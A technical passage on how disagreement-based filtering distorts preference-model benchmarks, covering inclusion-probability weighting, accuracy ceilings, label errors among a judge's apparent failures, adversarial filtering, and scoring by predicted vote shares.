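Suppose a collection has nine valid factual claims for every invalid moral one, and a controversy filter makes the two equally common. With the figures in the table, the gap would rise from 15.1 to 18.8 points in Chatbot Arena and fall from 13.4 to about 9 in HH-RLHF. People would appear to favor agreement more in Chatbot Arena and less in HH-RLHF, even though their choices had not changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking groups like these separately and reweighting them before training.

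### Weighting pairs by their chance of selection

Survey researchers have a standard correction for uneven selection. In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed weighting each member of a sample by one over its probability of being included. A pair with a one-in-eight chance of entering the benchmark would therefore count eight times, representing itself and seven similar pairs left out by chance.

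Let $c_i$ be 1 if a preference model predicts pair $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be the pair's inclusion probability (here $\pi$ is not the constant 3.14). The estimated accuracy on the source pool is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i},$$

where both sums run over the pairs in the benchmark.

Suppose 20 percent of the pairs in a pool of 10,000 are contested, and the designer randomly selects 1,000 contested pairs and 1,000 consensus pairs, on which people largely agree.

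| Kind of pair | In the pool | In the benchmark | Inclusion probability | Weight | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Consensus | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.9 |

The model gets 600 contested and 900 consensus pairs right, so its plain benchmark score is $1{,}500/2{,}000 = 0.75$. The weighted score is

$$\frac{600 \times 2 + 900 \times 8}{1{,}000 \times 2 + 1{,}000 \times 8} = \frac{8{,}400}{10{,}000} = 0.84,$$

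which is the model's accuracy on the pool. The 0.75 describes no real population, because it depends on the designer's decision to include equal numbers of both kinds. A designer should publish the two separate accuracies along with the weighted one, since someone who cares about contested pairs needs the 0.6.

The calculation assumes that selection was random within each group. If the designer had chosen the closest consensus pairs, on which the model scored only 0.8, the same weights would give 0.76. The inclusion probabilities have to describe how each pair was chosen, so the designer needs to record them during selection. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a pair with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected counts a thousand times, and a few such pairs can decide the result.

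### Pairs that had no chance of selection

Most filters in use don't select at random. A conflict filter keeps each conflict with probability 1 and each other pair with probability 0. All the pairs in the benchmark then have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the score. If the designer in the example had kept all 2,000 contested pairs and no others, the weighted score would be 0.6, the same as the unweighted one.

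No formula can recover the missing 0.84, because the benchmark has no information about the other 8,000 pairs. If the model got all of those wrong, its accuracy on the pool would be 0.12, and if it got them all right, it would be 0.92. Requiring a minimum number of pairs per user causes the same problem, because reweighting the heavy users can't show what the excluded light users would have chosen.

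Filters based on a few votes are less absolute, but the bias they introduce is still hard to correct. Four voters are far more likely to split 2–2 on a pair that divides people evenly than on one where most people agree, so the two kinds of pair need different weights. But the designer can't tell which kind a given pair is, because every pair that passed the filter has the same 2–2 vote.

A random sample of the source pool, drawn before any filtering, solves these problems. Suppose the designer draws 500 of the 10,000 pairs and labels them in the same way as the benchmark. About 100 will be contested pairs that the benchmark already contains, and the other 400 will be consensus pairs. Every consensus pair now has a 5 percent chance of inclusion and a weight of 20, while the contested pairs keep a weight of 1. With the same accuracies as before, the estimate is

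$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.6 + 400 \times 0.9 \times 20}{2{,}000 + 400 \times 20} = \frac{8{,}400}{10{,}000} = 0.84.$$

The 500 random pairs alone could give this estimate, with a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Combining them with the full set of contested pairs reduces the margin to about 2.4 points.

The designer can also compare the random sample with the benchmark to see how filtering changed the mix of subjects, response lengths and users, and to check whether two criteria that look opposed in the benchmark are opposed in the pool. The designer can estimate how much disagreement the filter missed by collecting more votes on the rejected pairs in the sample. If 40 of those 400 pairs divide people, the filter probably rejected about 800 contested pairs while keeping 2,000.

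The sample has to be drawn from the pool before the first filter is applied. If the designer draws it after requiring a minimum number of pairs per user, it will also leave out users with fewer pairs. When a user made only one choice, a personalised reward model has no earlier choices of theirs to learn from, but the designer can still test how well the model predicts that one.

The designer also has to decide which users the accuracy estimate should represent. Weighting by inclusion probability makes every pair in the pool count equally, so a person with 50 pairs counts 50 times as much as a person with one. To describe the average user instead, the designer can also divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs its user has in the pool. Both estimates describe only users in the pool. If many visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test models, a correctly weighted score describes those visitors.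 Estimating accuracy for people who use a chat model at work or at home requires a sample of their conversations.

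## How filtering changes difficulty and model rankings

A preference model that scores 65 percent on a benchmark may be weak, or 65 percent may be close to the highest achievable score because people disagree about the pairs or some labels are wrong. Filtering for disagreement changes both the level of disagreement and the proportion of wrong labels, so lower scores after filtering don't alone show that the benchmark has become a harder test of skill.

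Comparing a model's score with its accuracy ceiling, the highest score it could reach with the information it has, shows whether a low score comes from a weak model or from disagreement among people. The ceiling depends on whether the model can distinguish between users.

| How people feel about the pair | Ceiling if everyone gets the same answer | Ceiling if the model knows the person |
|---|---|---|
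| Everyone firmly prefers A | 100% | 100% |
| 60 percent firmly prefer A and 40 percent firmly prefer B | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it six times in ten | 60% | 60% |

Only the middle row offers anything to gain from personalisation.

### The ceiling for a model that gives everyone the same answer

Suppose a share $p_i$ of people prefer response A in pair $i$. A model that picks A matches a randomly chosen person with probability $p_i$, and one that picks B matches with probability $1-p_i$. The best it can do is side with the majority, so its ceiling over $N$ pairs is the mean majority share,

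$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

If a source pool has equal numbers of pairs with majority shares of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the ceiling is 70 percent. Keeping only the pairs with shares up to 0.6 lowers the ceiling to 55 percent. The 50 percent result on UF-P-2 is the extreme case, in which every pair splits the simulated users evenly.

Filtering also pushes the models' scores closer together. Suppose a model picks the majority's response on a fraction $c$ of pairs, whatever the size of the majority. Its expected accuracy is

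$$cM + (1-c)(1-M) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2c-1)\left(M-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A model that always picks the majority's choice scores 70 percent on the full pool, and one that picks it 80 percent of the time scores 62. On the filtered benchmark, they score 55 and 53. The difference in skill is the same, but the gap in scores shrinks from eight points to two, so a designer would need about 16 times as many pairs to detect it reliably. Rankings on a heavily filtered benchmark can therefore change by chance even if the filter doesn't favor any model.

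Dividing each model's lead over guessing by the ceiling's lead over guessing undoes the compression. The weaker model gets $0.12/0.20 = 0.6$ on the full pool and $0.03/0.05 = 0.6$ on the filtered one. Real models are probably worse at identifying narrow majorities than wide ones. If so, this ratio would fall after filtering, and the drop would reflect that weakness.

Estimating the ceiling takes more votes per pair than most datasets have. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports mean majority shares of 63 percent for MultiPref, 74 for HelpSteer2, 76 for PersonalLLM (where models supplied the ten judgments on each pair) and 84 for a set of Reddit summaries. Such shares are unreliable as ceilings when few people vote on each pair, because chance alone often produces a majority. If four people each toss a coin, the average majority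 share is 69 percent, since an exact 2–2 split comes up only three times in eight. MultiPref has four votes per pair but a share below 69 percent, which suggests that ties counted as partial votes. With three voters, coin tosses give 75 percent, so the HelpSteer2 figure is also a poor estimate of how far people agree.

A designer can avoid this inflation by using half the votes to find the majority's choice and the other half to measure its share. On an evenly divided pair, this gives 50 percent on average. The estimate is too low when the first half of the votes favors the wrong response, so the true ceiling lies between the two estimates.

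### The ceiling for a model that knows the person

People don't always repeat their own choices, which limits even a model that knows exactly what each person likes. Suppose their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If people repeat a share $r$ of their choices, solving $r = a^2+(1-a)^2$ gives the probability that they pick the response they really prefer:

$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}.$$

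Given the 68 percent repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model that always predicted the response a person really prefers would match 80 percent of their recorded choices.

The ceiling is lower if errors are more likely on some pairs than others. Suppose people are certain about 36 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64 percent. They would still repeat $0.36 + 0.32 = 68$ percent of their choices, but nobody could predict more than 68 percent of them. With independent errors, a repeat rate of 68 percent is compatible with any ceiling from 68 to 80 percent. The study measured one difference between pairs, whether the preference was slight or strong, and it matters little. Applying the formula separately gives ceilings of about 71 percent for slight preferences and 85 percent for strong ones, which average 79 percent. Sampling error matters more, since 75 repeated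 judgments would put the 80 percent figure anywhere between about 69 and 88 percent.

The reward model in the same study predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences, compared with 59.6 percent for a language-model judge. If people's own inconsistency limits accuracy to 85 percent, that inconsistency accounts for about 15 of the 27 points the reward model missed.

Filtering for split votes can lower this ceiling too, because votes also split when people hardly care which response they get. A repeat rate measured on the source pool may be too high for the benchmark, so the designer should ask people again about the pairs that passed the filter.

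### Why a judge's failures collect bad labels

Designers who want a harder benchmark sometimes keep the pairs where a strong judge disagrees with the label. This also keeps any pairs where the judge is right and the label is wrong.

Take 10,000 pairs that each have a clearly better response, with 5 percent of the labels wrong, and a judge that finds the better response 95 percent of the time. Among the 9,500 correct labels, the judge makes 475 mistakes. Among the 500 wrong labels, it picks the better response 475 times and seems to fail each time. Half of its 950 apparent failures are label errors. (On the other 25 pairs, the judge and the label are both wrong, so the pair looks fine.)

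The proportion gets worse as judges improve.

| Judge's true accuracy | Apparent failures that are label errors | Score of a perfect model on those failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 32% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% | 16% |

In the third row, every model whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's will score 50 percent on average, regardless of quality, because it loses as much on the bad labels as it gains on the real failures. In the last row, the ranking is reversed, with a perfect model scoring 16 percent and random guessing scoring 50 percent.

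Something similar can happen on contested pairs even when no label is wrong. A judge that always sides with the majority is marked wrong whenever the recorded voter was in the minority. If a benchmark is built from those failures, all its labels are minority choices, and a model that predicts the majority perfectly scores zero.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) selected a judge's failures more carefully than most papers do. It started from 620 pairs of answers in JudgeBench, which tests judges on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A model rewrote the wrong answer in each pair in ten ways, each meant to exploit a bias that the paper's method had found in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-32B then judged all 6,200 new pairs in both orders, and the researchers kept the 1,341 that it got wrong both times. Reviewers removed 163 of these (12 percent) because the two answers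 were equivalent, which left the 1,178 pairs that form JudgeBench-Pro.

The five models tested on the filtered set had error rates from 20.4 percent (Doubao-Seed-1.6) to 74.7 percent (GPT-4o). Guessing would give 50 percent, so GPT-4o's much higher rate means it wrongly prefers many of the same rewritten answers as Qwen3-32B, and the failures aren't peculiar to the filter model. The reviewers could clean the set because most of its questions have a right answer. They would have had no such answer to check against if the question had been which of two wedding toasts is better.

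Requiring failure in both orders also guards against selecting pairs because of a judge's random errors. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent judge on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. A designer who selects failures from a single run will therefore include some pairs that the same judge would get right on the next run.

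### Adversarial filtering before preference benchmarks

Removing the examples that a chosen model finds easy is called adversarial filtering. It became popular when language models began to outscore people on standard tests, and the most thorough study of what it does to rankings dates from then. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used an algorithm called AFLite, which they adapted to filter only test data:

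1. Partly train the filter model on the task and use it to turn each example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training examples, represented by these numbers.
3. Remove the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, shrink the training set in the same way, and repeat until few examples are easy enough to remove.

They ran this with 18 filter models on four datasets, two for natural language inference and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. None of the models was a chat model, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

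Stronger filter models produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After the strongest model filtered it, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing among the three labels would score 33. On both inference datasets, the filtered scores fell between about 35 and 45 percent, so a few examples could move a model several places, and the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. Rankings were more stable on the multiple-choice datasets, where stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order also depended on the filter model.

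Some of this reshuffling is expected when scores fall within a narrow range, but the drop in rank for models related to the filter is harder to explain this way. When the tested model and the filter came from the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in nearly every case (the weakest ones had no room to fall) and never rose. Phang and colleagues saw signs of a similar effect in ANLI, where people had written questions to make a model fail. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored about at chance.

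Each test example in the inference datasets had labels from five people, so the researchers could also check what kind of example survived filtering. The stronger the filter model, the less people agreed about the remaining examples. The researchers couldn't tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Low agreement is a mixed benefit for someone who wants contested examples, because the label-error arithmetic applies here too and filtering keeps mislabelled examples along with ambiguous ones. Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the unfairness more evenly, but would not stop contentious examples from accumulating. They also thought such examples should not be scored by accuracy against a majority label, and proposed collecting more labels and asking models to predict how people divide.

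### What the PersonalRewardBench scores mean

PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues filtered with a panel of five model judges, shows how hard it is to interpret scores after filtering. The table gives accuracy for preference models that had no information about the user.

| Preference model | On the filter panel? | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B judge | No | 54.2% | 51.7% |
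| Llama 3.1 8B judge | No | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B judge | Yes | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | Yes | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-8B judge | No | 61.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash judge | No | 63.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | No | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama reward models | No | 68.3–71.5% | 61.7–64.3% |

The Chatbot Arena test is small. The reward models' percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 284 pairs, and the judges' percentages mostly match whole numbers out of 568, which suggests that each judge saw every pair in both orders. A three-point gap, such as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best reward model, could easily be chance, but the 11-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B needs an explanation.

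The filter may have put the judges used to build it at a disadvantage. Suppose five judges each match the user's choice on 70 percent of pairs, with independent errors. Removing every pair on which all five agree eliminates 17 percent of the pairs, nearly all of which the judges got right. Each of the five then scores 64 percent on the remaining pairs, while an equally good judge from outside the panel still scores 70. An outside judge that matches the user on only 67 percent of all pairs would then rank above all five.

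This may well have lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini by a few points. It doesn't explain why the two smaller Llama judges, which weren't on the panel, did no better. Their similarity to the two Llama models on the panel might have lowered their scores. But Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of Llama 3.1 8B and also had a related model on the panel, scored nearly eight points higher, so some of the spread must come from the judges themselves.

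Another possibility is contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test data. The Chatbot Arena conversations are public, and Ryan and colleagues think it plausible that Google tuned its newer Gemini models on them. This would fit the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Gemini 2.0 Flash by five points on Chatbot Arena but trails it by half a point on PRISM, even though the fine-tuned reward models show that higher scores are possible there. The scores would fit equally well if Google had trained the newer model on other votes from the same site and it had learned what the site's visitors tend to like. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on votes cast after its training ended would help distinguish between these explanations.

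Neither account covers the fine-tuned reward models, which had no information about who was asking. Their scores were the earlier evidence that many of the retained pairs have a generally preferred response, and the ceiling lets us estimate how strong that preference is. If one of these models scores 71.5 percent on 284 pairs, give or take five points, the mean majority share among those pairs is probably at least two thirds.

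The reward models' training data included the test users' earlier choices, and about one in eight pairs in the Chatbot Arena part repeats a prompt that appears elsewhere in it. The models could therefore have learned some individual habits without knowing the users' names. This weakens the argument, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 20-point lead over guessing.

A panel of judges filters out only the examples its members agree on. This removes tastes the judges share with users, but it can leave tastes that Chatbot Arena's visitors share with one another and not with the judges. A reward model trained on about 23,000 of the site's comparisons could well have learned those remaining tastes. Of the three explanations, only this one accounts for the highest scores in the table. It also makes the low judge scores look more like evidence that the judges' tastes differ from users' than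 evidence that users disagree with one another.

The filter probably removed every unanimous pair, including those on which the judges disagreed with the user. If it had removed only the unanimous pairs on which the judges matched the user, Llama 3.3 70B would have been right on all 2,589 Chatbot Arena pairs that this step removed and on 57 percent of the 1,338 that it kept, or 85 percent overall. That seems too high for pairs that an earlier filter had picked because reasonable people might disagree about them. Removing every unanimous pair is also the better rule, since it doesn't depend on the label.

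Adding a description of each user raised the best reward model from 71.5 to 72.2 percent, or two more pairs out of 284. Three established personalisation methods, including VPL, scored 54 to 61 percent on Chatbot Arena, far below the reward models that ignored the user. The reward models learned from the unfiltered data, which the personalisation methods couldn't use because they need several earlier choices from each user. The gap therefore doesn't show that personalising makes predictions worse, and the filter affected the ranking through both the training data and the test.

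### Scoring predicted vote shares

Accuracy doesn't reward a model for predicting that people disagree about a pair. An alternative is to have the model predict the share of people who prefer response A and score the prediction by its squared distance from the real share. Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if the share of models that score A higher matches the share of people who prefer A. They argue that accuracy isn't meaningful for their purpose, because their data don't identify the annotators and they aren't trying to predict the majority's choice.

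The next table shows both measures for the earlier pool, where majority shares range from 0.5 to 0.9, and for the version filtered at 0.6. Lower squared error is better.

| Model | Accuracy, full pool | Accuracy, filtered | Squared error, full pool | Squared error, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the majority's choice | 70% | 55% | 0.110 | 0.205 |
| Predicts every share exactly | 70% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
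| Always predicts 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0.060 | 0.005 |

Accuracy can't separate the first two models, although one of them would lead a developer to think a 60/40 pair is settled. Squared error separates them clearly, and contested pairs no longer limit the best possible score. But as the last row shows, a model that has learned nothing and always predicts an even split gets an almost perfect score on the filtered benchmark. Scoring by vote shares therefore works only if the test also contains settled pairs, such as those in a random control sample of the source pool.

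*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a real example of two models that differ only in their confidence. The paper tested judges on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. A judge based on Gemma 2 9B agreed with the majority on 80.7 percent of pairs and had a squared error of 0.116. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which makes all of the judge's probabilities less extreme by the same rule without changing which response it favours. Agreement stayed at 80.7 percent, but the error fell to 0.084. Further training that rewarded accurate probabilities lowered the error to 0.076 and raised agreement to 87.1 percent.

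The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, not from people. In their test against human judgments, Li and colleagues compared their judges only with the majority of three experts. The results show that the two measures can give different results, but not that any of these judges can predict how real people's votes split.

Halpern and colleagues had human votes for all of their four datasets except PersonalLLM. They trained up to eight reward models in sequence, each on the errors that remained after the earlier ones. On all four datasets, two to four of these models combined had a lower squared error than any single model could reach by only picking a winner for each pair. That standard is easy to beat, judging from the table, because a single model that output a probability of 0.6 for a 60/40 pair could beat it too.

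Measuring squared error takes fewer votes per pair than one might expect. If $n$ people vote on a pair, $\hat p$ is the share of them who pick A and $q$ is the model's prediction, then on average

$$E\left[(q-\hat p)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The last term is noise from having only $n$ voters. For a 60/40 pair with four votes it is 0.06, so even a perfect model would appear to have that much error. The term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their expected ranking. This is an advantage over total variation, which required dozens of raters per item in *Forest vs Tree*. To learn how far a model is from perfect, the designer can subtract $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from each pair's measured error, which requires at least two votes.

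Which measure to use depends on what the preference model is for. A developer choosing one default answer for everybody, or deciding when to offer several, needs the vote shares. A developer who wants to give each user the answer they prefer needs individual accuracy, because a model can predict every 60/40 split exactly without being able to predict which users are in the 40 percent.

### Keeping selection apart from scoring

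Both measures become unreliable if the votes used to select a pair are also used to score it. In the earlier example, the designer kept only pairs with a 2–2 vote. Every model that gives everyone the same answer gets exactly 50 percent against those four votes, so the benchmark can't rank such models. A new panel would have an average minority share of about 36 percent, so the best possible model would get about 64 percent and weaker models would get less. Squared error has the opposite problem, because a model can get a perfect score against the old votes by predicting 50/50 for every pair without examining any of them.

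The designer should therefore have one group of people select the pairs and another label them. There is no second group when each pair has a single vote from the person who wrote the prompt, as in Chatbot Arena. The selection rule can then use the prompt, the responses and whether model judges agree with one another, but it shouldn't compare anything with the vote.

The models that did the filtering need to stay out of the ranking, or at least appear in a separate list. Leaving out only those exact models isn't enough, because relatives of the filter model dropped in rank in 2021. Even unrelated models may be too similar to the filter models. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models and people compared responses from the point of view of users described to them. When ties were excluded, the models agreed with one another 92 percent of the time and the people 58 percent. The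 samples were very small, and the researchers had chosen some of the examples because the models agreed on them, so the gap is probably exaggerated. If it is roughly right, filters that use different companies' models will remove mostly the same pairs.

A designer can measure how much the choice of filter matters by filtering the source pool several times, each time with a panel that leaves out one family of models. The designer can then compare any two models on pairs that neither model's family helped to select. If the two models change order from panel to panel, the designer should report them as tied.
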